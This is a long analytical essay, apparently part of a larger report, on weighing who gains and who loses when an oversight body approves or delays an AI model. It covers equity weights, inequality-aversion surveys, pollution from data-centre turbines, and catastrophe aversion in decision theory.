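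Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a similar separation for AI. They distinguish the harm or benefit that a system's output causes, the "morally arbitrary" factors that should make no difference to it, and the "morally decisive" factors that can justify a difference. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d).

Here b is the harm or benefit, s and s′ are two groups that differ only in arbitrary ways, d is the decisive factor, and F is the distribution of outcomes. Suppose a health chatbot gives worse advice in Bengali than in English to people with the same symptoms. It fails the test because their medical need is the same and only their language differs. It would not fail merely for putting more effort into helping sicker people.

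The formula doesn't specify which factors belong in which category, and AI raises cases that are harder to classify than language. Delaying a new medical technology harms an 80-year-old more than a 20-year-old. Some people will consider this unjust to the old, while others will reply that the old have already had the years the young still hope for.

### From deprivation to exposure

In the screening study, deprivation identified people in worse health and also predicted who would return the kit. With AI, an oversight body may need different characteristics for these two purposes. Income shows who could absorb losing £2,000 to a fraudster. Country affects which laws protect a person and how well a model works in their language, and age affects how long someone can wait for a cure.

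Exposure is the only characteristic with no real counterpart in the screening study. A person with none of the usual signs of disadvantage may still live downwind of a data centre or have medical records at a clinic with no security staff.

An analyst needs to know how many people are in each group, and the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. Four characteristics with five levels each make 625 groups. Asaria and colleagues had only 20 groups, but they had no data on how their characteristics overlapped, so they assumed that each was distributed independently of the others.

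The measure of uptake needs a bigger change to work for AI systems. A man who ignores his screening kit gets no direct benefit or harm from screening, but a woman who has never used an image generator can still be the subject of a faked picture. The analysis therefore needs separate figures for the share of a group that uses a system and the share harmed by other people's use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of students use a new AI assistant and each get £100 of value from it a year, while 0.5% of students each lose £1,000 a year to fraudsters who use it. The average student gains £60 and loses £5, ending up £55 ahead. Suppose also that only 10% of pensioners use the assistant, each getting the same £100 of value, while 2% each lose £1,000 to the fraudsters. The average pensioner gains £10 and loses £20, ending up £10 behind. If the two groups are the same size, the average person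 gains £22.50, so an analysis that reported only that average would support approval without showing that pensioners are worse off on average.

An oversight body will rarely have good figures for all of this, but researchers have used distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) with poor data before. In *Distributional impact of the Malawian Essential Health Package*, Arnold, Nkhoma and Griffin (2020) had average effects for dozens of treatments but almost no trial results by income. They spread each treatment's average benefit over five wealth groups, using household survey data on who had been ill and who had sought care. For a rotavirus vaccine, the average benefit was 0.14 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) averted per child, at an extra cost of $0.69. Malawi's health service could avert one such year for every $61, so spending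 the $0.69 elsewhere would have averted about 0.01 (0.69 ÷ 61), leaving a net benefit of 0.13 per child.

Surveys of who uses AI, and for what, could do the same job. But this method assumes a treatment works equally well for everyone who gets it. Arnold and colleagues also found that their conclusions about individual treatments were sensitive to assumptions about use, disease and opportunity cost.

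### What a six-week delay costs, and whom

When an oversight body delays or refuses a model, the opportunity cost is the benefit the model would have brought. An analyst who has already counted that benefit as a gain from approval must not count it again as a cost of refusal.

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks is a useful test because the people who lose from it are easy to overlook. Customers kept the models they already had, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay hurts people who would have used the next model, or benefited from others' use of it, between its original release date and the later one. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects, so whatever they would have built will be delayed or never built.

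A six-week delay in pretraining may delay benefits by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and the company can use what it learns when training starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The group did not model benefits, but a model that is better at designing a virus is probably also better at designing a vaccine, so benefits may be delayed by a similar amount. Customers can also turn to a rival, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes.

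The number of deaths caused by a delay depends heavily on whether it lasts days or weeks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide from disease, ageing and other causes. Suppose that medicine developed with AI will eventually prevent 1% of them, or 1,700 a day. A delay postpones all the benefits, so the loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the eventual daily benefit. In a delay of two and a half days, 4,250 people die who would otherwise have lived, and in the full six weeks, 71,400 do. The 1% is invented, and no one can yet measure the true figure, but the calculation shows what an oversight body would have to estimate.

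These losses would fall mostly on people who are old or gravely ill now. A healthy 30-year-old who will need the treatment at 70 loses nothing from a six-week delay. Love-Koh and colleagues found a different pattern for the NHS, where people under 20 bear a quarter of the health losses from a budget cut. Amodei's own family suffered a loss from late treatment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay in which he first called for a slower pace, he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

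Refusing a technology altogether divides people by age even more sharply. Bostrom considers a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at once, with some chance that it kills everyone, and never launching it. If people have L₀ years left without it and L₁ years if the launch succeeds, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − L₀/L₁. He takes 40 years as the average time people have left. If success adds 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. (In his main example, ageing becomes curable, people can expect another 1,400 years and the limit rises to 97%.)

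Older and younger people can have conflicting interests in a launch. With the same 20-year gain, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. If the actual risk were 40%, launching would lengthen the older person's expected life and shorten the younger person's. This test counts only each person's own remaining years, and many 80-year-olds would not gamble with their grandchildren's lives on those terms. Still, an oversight body that used Bostrom's average would miss the conflict.

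### Harms that researchers have measured

The most detailed figures on harm to non-users concern air pollution from the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border. Mississippi let them operate as temporary equipment, exempt from the emission limits in a power plant's permit. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings from 2026 with those from the same days and hours of the two previous years. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs, had risen by about half near the turbines, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States.

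About 116,000 people live in the resulting hotspot. Of these, 76% are Black, compared with 52% in the surrounding Tennessee county and 33% in the Mississippi one. The share living below the poverty line is 27%, compared with 18% and 10% in those counties. The nearest recently active official monitor for the gas was 25 kilometres away.

Many of the deaths occur far from the turbines, because the emissions turn into fine particles over several hours while the wind carries them. Qiang and colleagues estimate that only half the deaths occur within about 150 kilometres. They put the total at 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect American adults. Neither number includes childhood asthma or the effects of ozone. An analysis by group would therefore need separate rows for the hotspot and for people far downwind, most of whom will not know about Colossus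 2.

National averages also hide large local differences. In *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues projected that air pollution from American data centres could cause more than $20 billion a year in health damage by 2028. In the worst-affected counties, the cost per household was about seven times the national average. Those figures cover all data centres, so an oversight body deciding on a single model would have to work out that model's share, which is hard when one building serves many models.

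Other measured harms come from software that misjudges what people say. Truong and colleagues cite research in which automatic measures of toxic language flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. When a website uses such a tool to remove posts, the people whose posts are removed did not choose the tool.

Economists have studied the cost of medical AI more than who benefits from it. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 40 economic studies, of which 21 found that the AI saved money and another 17 found that it was worth its cost. The savings came mainly from replacing or assisting people in routine tasks such as reading scans, so a country with low wages probably has less to gain. A second review, *Economic Evaluations and Equity in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points to gaps in the evidence on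 how these tools affect equity once hospitals use them. A scanner that saves money on average could still miss more tumours in one group of patients than in another, just as the aneurysm programme passed its test even though the most deprived fifth lost.

Fraud and faked images are harder to measure than pollution. Police can count reported frauds, but a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message, and a woman may never learn that someone has faked a picture of her. The analysis should still include both harms, with wide ranges instead of single figures, because omitting them has the same effect as counting them as zero.

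### Where the translation fails

Asaria and colleagues confine DCEA to health benefits and to costs that fall on the health budget. They do not offer it as a general method for programmes with important effects outside health, which is where most of an AI model's effects fall. QALYs can cover a wrong diagnosis or deaths from polluted air, but they cannot easily cover stolen savings, a lost job or a faked image.

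Using money instead can introduce its own bias. In *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*, Bedi, Yoden and Pandya (2026) recommend DCEA for climate policy and warn against valuing health by each population's willingness to pay. Richer people can pay more, so this method values their health more. Suppose a rich country values a healthy year at $100,000 and a poor one at $5,000. A model that gives the rich country one extra year and takes ten from the poor one would show a net benefit of $50,000. An analyst can avoid this by using one value for everyone, or by keeping health, money and rights in separate columns. Separate columns are more transparent, but the oversight body must then make the comparison itself.

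The second difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. The NHS, by contrast, knew the single use of its screening kits before it posted any. According to Truong and colleagues, the link between what a generative model produces and who is helped or harmed is unclear even after release. Analysts can write scenarios for the likely uses, but they will leave out any use they fail to imagine.

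A new AI model also has no trial population. Asaria and colleagues took their uptake figures from a pilot with three rounds, and Premji and colleagues had ten years of records on two million men. An AI developer may replace its model within months, before anyone could collect such records. A company could give a new model to a random selection of users and compare them with people who had to wait, which would measure the benefits fairly well. It would measure harm to third parties much less well, because a fraudster in the first group can rob someone in the second. Qiang and colleagues could measure the pollution from Colossus 2 only after the turbines were running and people were breathing it.

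Another problem arises when effects cross borders. The NHS pays for its screening programmes and looks after most of the people who gain or lose from them. Mississippi authorised the turbines at Southaven, but Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the resulting deaths occur in other states. They also estimate that fitting new turbines with a device that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would, over 30 years, prevent damage worth about one and a half times the device's cost if people in every state are counted. If only people in Mississippi are counted, the device would cost more than the damage it prevents.

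## Giving more weight to people who are worse off

A row for each group shows who gains and who loses from an approval, but an oversight body still has to decide what to do when one group gains more than another loses. If it simply adds up the rows, the larger gain outweighs the smaller loss, regardless of which group is worse off. An analyst can instead apply equity weights, multiplying each group's gain or loss by a number that is higher for worse-off groups before adding up the results. Economists have a standard formula for these weights, and researchers in several countries have asked the public how much higher the weights should be for people who are worse off.

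### How the weights follow from one number

Suppose half of a population can expect 62 years in full health and the other half 74, so that the average is 68. What number of years, if everyone had it, would be as good as this unequal arrangement? Someone who cares only about the total will say 68. Someone who dislikes the gap will settle for less, and the number they settle for is the equally distributed equivalent (EDE). The economist Anthony Atkinson published a formula for it in 1970, for incomes. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, applied it to health. With a term that cancels out removed, it is

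EDE = [Σ fᵢ Hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

Hᵢ is the expected lifetime health of people in group i, fᵢ is that group's share of the population, and Σ sums over the groups. The inequality aversion parameter, ε, sets how much the gap matters. At ε = 0 the EDE is the average, 68. At ε = 1 the formula is undefined, so the EDE is the geometric mean, 67.7. At ε = 10.95, the value Robson and colleagues arrived at, the EDE is 65.4. Someone with that much aversion to inequality would give up 2.6 years of average health to close the 12-year gap.

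The weights depend on how much the EDE rises when one group's health rises slightly. Differentiating the EDE with respect to Hᵢ gives fᵢ × (EDE/Hᵢ)^ε. The share fᵢ appears only because a larger group moves the total more, so the weight per person is (EDE/Hᵢ)^ε. Since the EDE is the same for everybody, this weight is proportional to Hᵢ^(−ε). A year of health for the poorer half therefore counts (74/62)^ε times as much as a year for the richer half, which is 1.19 times at ε = 1 and about 6.9 times at ε = 10.95.

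Atkinson's weights depend on the ratio between two groups' health. Another economist, Serge-Christophe Kolm, proposed a version that depends on the absolute gap:

EDE = −(1/α) ln[Σ fᵢ e^(−αHᵢ)].

The parameter α replaces ε, and the weight is proportional to e^(−αHᵢ). Robson and colleagues put α at 0.15, so a gap of 12 years gives a relative weight of e^(0.15 × 12), or about 6. The two versions give similar weights on today's figures, but the weights change differently when everyone's health improves. If AI-assisted medicine added ten healthy years to every life, the gap would still be 12 years and Kolm's weight would stay at 6, while Atkinson's would fall from 6.9 to 5.4. If it increased everyone's healthy years by a tenth, Atkinson's weight would stay at 6.9 and Kolm's would rise to 7.2, because the gap would have grown to 13.2 years.

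Robson and colleagues applied the weights to the two reminder letters for bowel cancer screening. In their figures, the universal letter gains 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people and the targeted letter 3,850, a somewhat wider difference than in the original study. With ε at 10.95, the gain in EDE terms is 3,260 for the universal letter and 3,310 for the targeted one, so the targeted letter comes out ahead. Both figures are lower than the unweighted gains because better-off people gain more from either letter, but the universal letter's figure falls further. The order switches at an ε of about 8, which means counting a gain to the poorest fifth roughly four times as much as a gain to the richest.

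### Asking the public

The figure of 10.95 comes from an online survey of 244 people in England. They watched an animation about health inequality and learned that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Then they chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always added seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B added three years for the richest fifth, and its gain for the poorest fell by one year with each choice, from eight to two.

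Someone who wants only the largest total prefers B at eight years, is indifferent at seven, where both programmes add ten years in total, and chooses A below seven. The later a person switches to A, the more total health they are willing to give up for the poorest fifth. The median respondent chose B at four years and A at three, so the researchers took 3.5 years as the point of indifference. At 3.5 years, B would leave the two groups with 65.5 and 77 years, while A would leave them with 65 and 81. These two outcomes are equally good when ε is 10.95.

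About 82% of the English respondents would give up some total health to narrow the gap, 16% favoured the richer group, and only 3% wanted to maximise the total. Some 27% would accept a smaller gain even for the poorest fifth if the gap narrowed. No value of ε can represent this view, because in Atkinson's formula a gain to anyone is always an improvement.

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked 965 Americans nearly the same questions in March 2023. More than half gave inconsistent answers, such as switching back and forth, which left 440 to analyse. The median ε was 9.1 and the implied weight 7.2. The median American switched at the same point as the median respondent in England, and ε was lower only because the American questionnaire assumed a wider starting gap, 58 years against 72.

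Americans disagreed much more than the English respondents had. While 33% favoured the richer group and 41% were strict egalitarians, only 35 of the 440 people gave the median answer. Haste may explain some of this disagreement, since the 132 people who chose A every time and the 154 who chose B every time may have held firm convictions or may have been rushing through the survey. Shimamoto and colleagues raise this possibility, and their timing data give it some support. The median answer implied a weight of 3.8 among the 217 people who spent at least ten minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the video, and 2.6 among the 104 who spent at least fifteen. The corresponding values of ε are about 6.2 and 4.5, both too low to justify the targeted letter.

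The questions are also coarse around the median. In the American study, the next answer below the median gives a weight of 3.8, and the next one above gives an infinite weight. This is why Robson and colleagues could report a 95% confidence interval from 10.95 to 10.95, which reflects the spacing of the possible answers more than the precision of the estimate. They also cite an earlier face-to-face English study of the same type that put ε at 28.9. At that value, with life expectancies of 62 and 74, a year for the poorest fifth would be worth about 166 years for the richest fifth.

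A survey from China casts doubt on the form of Atkinson's formula. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked 500 adults to compare programmes that divided 100 life years among different numbers of 20-year-old patients. When each patient stood to gain less than about 4.6 years, respondents tended to spread the benefit over many people. Above that, they tended to prefer larger gains for fewer people. Atkinson's formula cannot produce the second preference, because it always favours spreading the benefit among patients who start out equal. Approval decisions can involve gains this large, such as decades of extra life for a few thousand people from a cure.

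These surveys support giving some extra weight to people in worse health. They are much weaker evidence for a weight of seven. If an oversight body's decision depends on a weight that high, it should say so.

### The measure of health changes the weight

Even after ε is chosen, the weight depends on how the analyst measures lifetime health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) calculates lifetime health in England in several ways from the same data. The most deprived fifth can expect 66.4 quality-adjusted years and the least deprived fifth 77.6. For years of self-reported good health, the figures are 51.4 and 70.0. At ε = 10, the most deprived fifth gets a weight of 4.79 if health is measured in quality-adjusted years and 21.69 if it is measured in years of self-reported good health.

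The second measure exaggerates the gap because it counts a year in good health as one and any other year as zero, as if the person were dead. Poorer people spend more years in less than good health, so this rule lowers their total more. Skarda and colleagues suggest replacing the one and the zero with the average quality of life that people in each state report, then reducing the values further for deprived areas, where the burden of illness is heavier. Many countries have only the two-valued data, so oversight bodies will often face this problem when they weigh harms outside the richest health systems.

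Giving more weight to people who are worse off can change the decision on the aneurysm scans, which gained 317 QALYs overall but left the most deprived fifth 106 QALYs worse off. If ε is 10.95 and the least deprived fifth has a weight of one, then with the quality-adjusted figures the loss of 106 QALYs counts as 590 and the other four groups' combined gain of 423 counts as 601, so the programme almost exactly breaks even. With the good-health figures, the loss counts as about 3,080 and the gain as 764, so the programme does far more harm than good.

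The second calculation misuses the survey, however. Robson and colleagues' respondents saw quality-adjusted figures, and an ε of 10.95 fits their answers to those figures. If they had seen 51.4 and 70.0 years and switched at the same point, ε would have been about 6.6 and the weight about 7.7. People's answers seem to determine the weight more firmly than they determine ε, as the English and American results also suggest. An analyst who applies an ε estimated with one measure of health to another measure can therefore get a weight that the survey answers don't support.

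### Weighting pounds and dollars

AI systems also cost people money, and here the argument for weights is partly about measurement. A stolen £500 does more damage to a cleaner than to a surgeon. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, argues that an analysis in unweighted dollars is biased against people on low incomes, since the same loss of welfare shows up as fewer dollars when a poorer person suffers it. The usual correction is to multiply each dollar by

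w = (y/yₘ)^(−ε),

where y is the person's income, yₘ is the median income, and ε is now the speed at which an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The US government chose 1.4 in 2023. At that value, a dollar counts as $2.64 for someone on half the median income and as 38 cents for someone on twice the median.

The equation has the same form as the health weight, but the two values of ε are not comparable because incomes differ far more than healthy lifespans do. With ε at 1.4, a person who earns a quarter as much as another gets seven times the weight. Giving a person with 62 healthy years seven times the weight of a person with 74 would take an ε of about 11.

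The reasons for the two weights can also differ. In *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson distinguish utilitarian weights, which reflect only the greater value of money to a poor person, from prioritarian weights, which also give extra importance to improving the lives of the badly off. A utilitarian could support a high weight on a cleaner's stolen savings and still send the universal screening letter, because utilitarianism values a healthy year equally whoever lives it.

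Analysts can easily count poverty twice if they value every healthy year at the same average sum and then apply income weights. The uniform sum already values poor people's health at more than they could afford to pay. Ferranna and colleagues advise adjusting such averages to each group's circumstances before applying weights. For an AI system that causes both fraud and illness, it is simpler to apply income weights to the stolen money but not to the lost years of health.

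American agencies had little time to use the official weights. The Office of Management and Budget included them in Circular A-4, its guidance on federal cost-benefit analysis, in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. While the new version was in place, Acland worked on an analysis for the Food and Drug Administration that he describes as the first weighted one to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

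Britain has moved the other way. The Treasury's Green Book, its guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, already allowed income weights, and the 2026 edition more strongly encourages their use where relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits in one market pass through to others, which makes the weights harder to apply. A faster railway may save commuters time and then raise their rents, leaving landlords with much of the gain. Similarly, if a bank saves money by automating its call centre with AI, an analyst has to know whether customers or shareholders receive the savings before choosing a weight.

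The weights also make standing, or whose gains and losses count, matter more. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) normally limits an appraisal to people who live in the United Kingdom. Suppose an AI-assisted fraud also takes money from people abroad whose incomes are a twentieth of the British median. At ε = 1.4, each pound they lose would count as 66. Leaving them out gives each pound a weight of zero, and whether ε should be 1.2 or 1.6 is a minor question compared with whether to count them at all.

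### Why not leave redistribution to taxes?

Many economists accept that a pound matters more to the poor but still reject the weights, because they think taxes and benefits can help poor people at lower cost. Suppose a rule costs a household on twice the median income £100 and is worth £50 to a household on half the median. At ε = 1.4, the weighted benefit is £132 and the weighted cost is £38, so the rule passes. But if the government instead taxed the richer household £100 and delivered £80 of it to the poorer one, the poorer household would be £30 better off than under the rule, and the richer one would be no worse off.

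This objection is strong for some AI harms. In the invented example of the AI assistant, students came out £55 ahead on average and pensioners £10 behind because of fraud. Together, an average student and an average pensioner get £70 of value from the assistant and lose £25 to fraud. A levy on users, in proportion to the value they get from the assistant, could refund every victim and still leave the average student about £39 ahead and the average pensioner about £6 ahead. Both groups would be better off than if the oversight body refused the model.

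But the levy has to exist. Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, and a pensioner gains nothing from compensation that is never paid. An oversight body seldom has the power to tax, and a company's safety board never does. No tax system covers both a developer in California and a fraud victim in Lagos. The practical answer is to count a transfer only when someone has committed to paying it. HM Treasury's rules offer some support for this, because analysts must show in their distributional analysis which groups a transfer leaves better or worse off, even though it cancels out in the national total.

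Money cannot undo some other harms. Damages may help a woman whose face appears in a faked sexual image, but they cannot make the people who saw it forget it. Paying a dead man's family does not give him more years of life. For these harms, the case for deciding with weights, instead of relying on taxes, is much stronger. It is still incomplete, because a government can sometimes make up a loss to a group when it cannot make it up to each person. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £20,000, about £2.1 million of extra care in the most deprived areas would replace the 106 QALYs that people there lost because of the aneurysm scans. Most of the people who gained would not be the ones who lost, so anyone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals rather than areas will find this remedy inadequate. It would also fail if the harm were large enough to destroy the health service that had to provide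 the extra care.

### Five households

As a person's income approaches zero, their income weight approaches infinity, so a handful of very poor people can decide the outcome for everyone. Hahn and Muller (2023) call this a "dictator paradox" in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*.

Hahn and Muller tested this on a proposal to tighten the American limit on fine particles in the air, using a sample of about 242,000 households. Without weights, the tighter limit had benefits of $441 million a year and costs of $74 million. When they adjusted the value of reducing risk to each household's income and then weighted every household's benefits and costs, they found a net loss of $11.6 billion. Five households with almost no income accounted for about $7 billion of that loss. When they instead sorted the same households into four income groups and used each group's average income, they found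 a net benefit of $436 million.

The reversal depends heavily on the assumption that everyone pays an equal share of the cost of cleaner air. A household with almost no income cannot pay as much as a surgeon's, but the calculation assumes it does, and a weight in the millions means that payment counts as an enormous loss. In Hahn and Muller's alternative, where households pay in proportion to their income, the weighted result is positive again. It turns negative once every household has to pay at least about $17 a year. They also concede that measuring consumption instead of income might give less dramatic results, since people with no income in a given year may still be living on savings or help from relatives.

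Acland's remedy is to limit weights to between 0.2 and 5, which leaves about 85% of American households unaffected. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency treats every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at the 5th percentile. Acland admits that his limits are arbitrary, and Hahn and Muller worry about how such cut-offs affect the very poorest. Still, a cap that everyone can see seems better than letting the outcome depend on five survey responses, which would also be arbitrary.

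Health weights avoid the problem as long as analysts apply them to large groups, because no fifth of the English population has a healthy life expectancy near zero. The weights can become extreme when applied to individuals. At ε = 10.95, a year for someone who will die at 20 after a life in full health would count almost three million times as much as a year for someone who can expect 77.6. A weighted analysis of a deadly accident could therefore give very different answers depending on whether it used people's prospects before the accident or their actual lifespans.

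### Whose values the weights express

Critics also complained that officials had written their own view of fairness into the American weights and presented it as society's. The 2023 circular was withdrawn after a change of president, which gives this complaint some support. A developer planning a model two years ahead cannot rely on a weight that lasts only as long as an administration.

Part of the formula, ε, can be estimated from evidence. Economists infer how quickly money loses value as people get richer from the way they save and buy insurance, and Acland cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0. At half the median income, that range gives weights between 2.3 and 4. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0, though for a different purpose, comparing present with future benefits. The estimates differ, but all of them imply that a pound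 is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Refusing to use weights amounts to setting ε at zero, which none of this evidence supports.

How much extra priority to give people who are worse off is an ethical question that studies of insurance purchases can't answer. Ferranna and colleagues think analysts should present results under several sets of weights and leave the choice to policymakers. In 2025 NICE planned to measure effects on health inequality without weighting them. Analysts can also report the weight at which the decision would change. For the AI assistant, with equal numbers of students and pensioners and no levy, approval stops being worthwhile once a pensioner's pound counts more than 5.5 times as much as a student's. People who disagree about fairness can all use that figure, and many will find that their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

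### Worse off, or more exposed

The students and pensioners also show that equity weights leave out the risk from the AI system. The pensioners lose more because fraudsters reach more of them, but we can't tell from this difference in exposure which group is poorer or in worse health. Atkinson's health weight is based on a group's lifetime health, and the income weight is based on a person's income.

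Many students have lower incomes this year than many pensioners. An analyst who used annual income could therefore give the students' gains more weight, which would strengthen the case for approving a system that harms the pensioners. Using lifetime income might reverse the weighting, since most students will earn much more later. The health weights avoid part of this problem by using lifetime health.

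The people most exposed to a harm are sometimes also poorer. People living near the Southaven turbines breathe more of the exhaust than most Americans, and a larger share of them are poor than in the surrounding counties, so an analysis would record a large harm and give it a high weight. But a successful actress belongs to one of the groups most likely to appear in faked sexual images, and her income would give her a weight below one. An analyst following the formula would therefore discount any money she lost because of such an image.

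Fixing this with a second weight for exposure would count exposure twice, because it already determines the size of the loss in each row. The average pensioner's loss of £20 is four times the average student's £5 because fraudsters hit pensioners four times as often. If the analyst then multiplied the pensioners' loss by four for exposure, it would count as sixteen times the students' loss, although the risk is only four times as high.

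## Scattered harms and catastrophes

Equity weights set how much each person's loss counts, but they do not account for whether the losses happen separately or all at once. Consider three hypothetical AI systems, each affecting the same million people, who are equally healthy and well off. The first is a medical assistant that gives each user an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of fatal advice. The second is a biology model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills all one million people. The third is a hospital control system that will shut down the ventilators of ten known patients.

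Each system has ten expected deaths, calculated as 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 for the assistant and the biology model and 10 × 1 for the hospital system. Because everyone starts out equally well off, weighting deaths by how well off people are leaves the totals equal. Yet the assistant has a more than 97% chance of killing between 4 and 17 people, while the biology model will almost certainly kill nobody. Someone who thought only of their own safety would have no reason to prefer one of these two to the other. The hospital system is certain to kill ten people and poses no danger to the other 999,990.

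Of the three, only the epidemic could meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread, with probability moved from the middle towards both extremes. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the narrower spread. By this definition, the biology model is the most catastrophic of the three systems and the hospital system is the least, since its death toll cannot vary. Someone who disliked catastrophes and looked only at the number of deaths would therefore choose the hospital system over the medical assistant, while someone who wanted people to share risks fairly would choose the assistant.

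### Keeney's result

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that this conflict is general. The argument in Keeney (1980), *Equity and Public Risk*, needs only two people. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values that an oversight body puts on zero, one and two deaths. If a known person is certain to die, the value is u(1). If each person instead faces an independent 50% risk, both survive with probability ¼, one dies with probability ½, and both die with probability ¼. A body that prefers the independent risks, because they treat the two people alike, must hold that

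¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1).

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

The left side is now the value of a coin flip that kills both people or neither, and the right side is the value of one certain death. Anyone who accepts the first line has to accept the second, so a body that prefers fair risks must also prefer the more catastrophic option. The same holds in larger groups, where such a body must be willing to gamble on how many people die and would have to choose the biology model over the medical assistant.

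The proof depends on two assumptions: that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die, and that the value of a risky option is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Most responses reject one of these assumptions, but one accepts the conclusion and tries to justify it.

### Drawing lots

Suppose the two people draw lots and the loser dies. Each has a 50% risk, as fairness seems to require, and there is no chance that both die. But if only the number of deaths matters, drawing lots is no better than picking the victim in advance. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of reasoning in 1967 because a lottery at least gives each person a fair chance. If he is right, the single value u(1) does not represent both the death of a chosen victim and the death of someone who lost a fair draw, so the first line of the proof is wrong. An oversight body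 can then want fair risks and still refuse the coin flip.

Diamond judges options ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judged ex post, by how people actually fare, holding a lottery is as bad as choosing the victim, since one person dies either way. Diamond's view runs into a problem after the draw, when prospects are unequal again and the loser can ask for another draw on the same grounds. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, raise the general problem that a planner who judges ex ante may choose a plan and later depart from it while applying the same method.

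Keeney's later paper with Winkler, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), treats the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the result as separate considerations. A body can then weigh all three, but it has to decide how many extra deaths it would accept for a fairer process. It also can't adopt every attractive principle of fairness at once. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examines six such principles for a society of two people and works out which are compatible.

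Keeney's original proof also assumes that one person's death makes another's no more or less likely. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and derive the conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes them more catastrophic. Correlation matters a great deal for AI because copies of a model share its faults. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and it misreads a rare type of scan, they will probably all make the mistake. If they used several unrelated models of equal quality, each patient's risk would be the same, but the errors would be less likely to occur together. An oversight body can sometimes make a catastrophe less likely in this way without increasing anyone's risk.

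### Averaging the equally distributed equivalents

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey develops a method that accepts Keeney's conclusion. An analyst finds the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of each possible outcome and then takes the probability-weighted average of these figures, rather than judging people's prospects ex ante.

Suppose that people live either 70 years or 30, and that ε is 2. If half of them are certain to die at 30, the EDE is

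1 / (½ × 1/70 + ½ × 1/30) = 42 years.

If a coin flip decides whether everyone lives to 70 or everyone dies at 30, everyone fares equally in either outcome. The two EDEs are therefore 70 and 30, which average 50. The average lifespan is 50 years in both cases, so the eight-year difference is entirely a penalty for inequality, which does not apply to the shared disaster.

The penalty can justify very large gambles. If half the people are certain to die early, the outcome scores 42 years at ε = 2. Exposing everyone to a 70% chance of early death scores the same (70 − 40 × 0.7 = 42), so the method favours exposing everyone to any chance below 70%. At ε = 10.95, the figure from the English survey, the certain deaths score 32.2 years and the limit rises to about 95%.

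Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, shows the same pattern with two people who each have a 50% chance of surviving. The average EDE is 81 if exactly one of them will die, 83 if their risks are independent and 85 if they live or die together. Adler rejects the method for a different reason. Its ranking of two options can depend on the well-being of people whom the decision does not affect. In one example, the ranking reverses when a third person's well-being changes, although that person fares the same under either option. Before approving an AI system, an oversight body that applied the method literally could have to find out how well people lived in past centuries.

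The method still has some merit. When everyone will share one fate, its result matches the one each person would get by averaging their own possible lifespans, and no unlucky group's loss is hidden in the average. This is an argument for not penalising shared risks, but a weak reason to prefer them so strongly to scattered ones.

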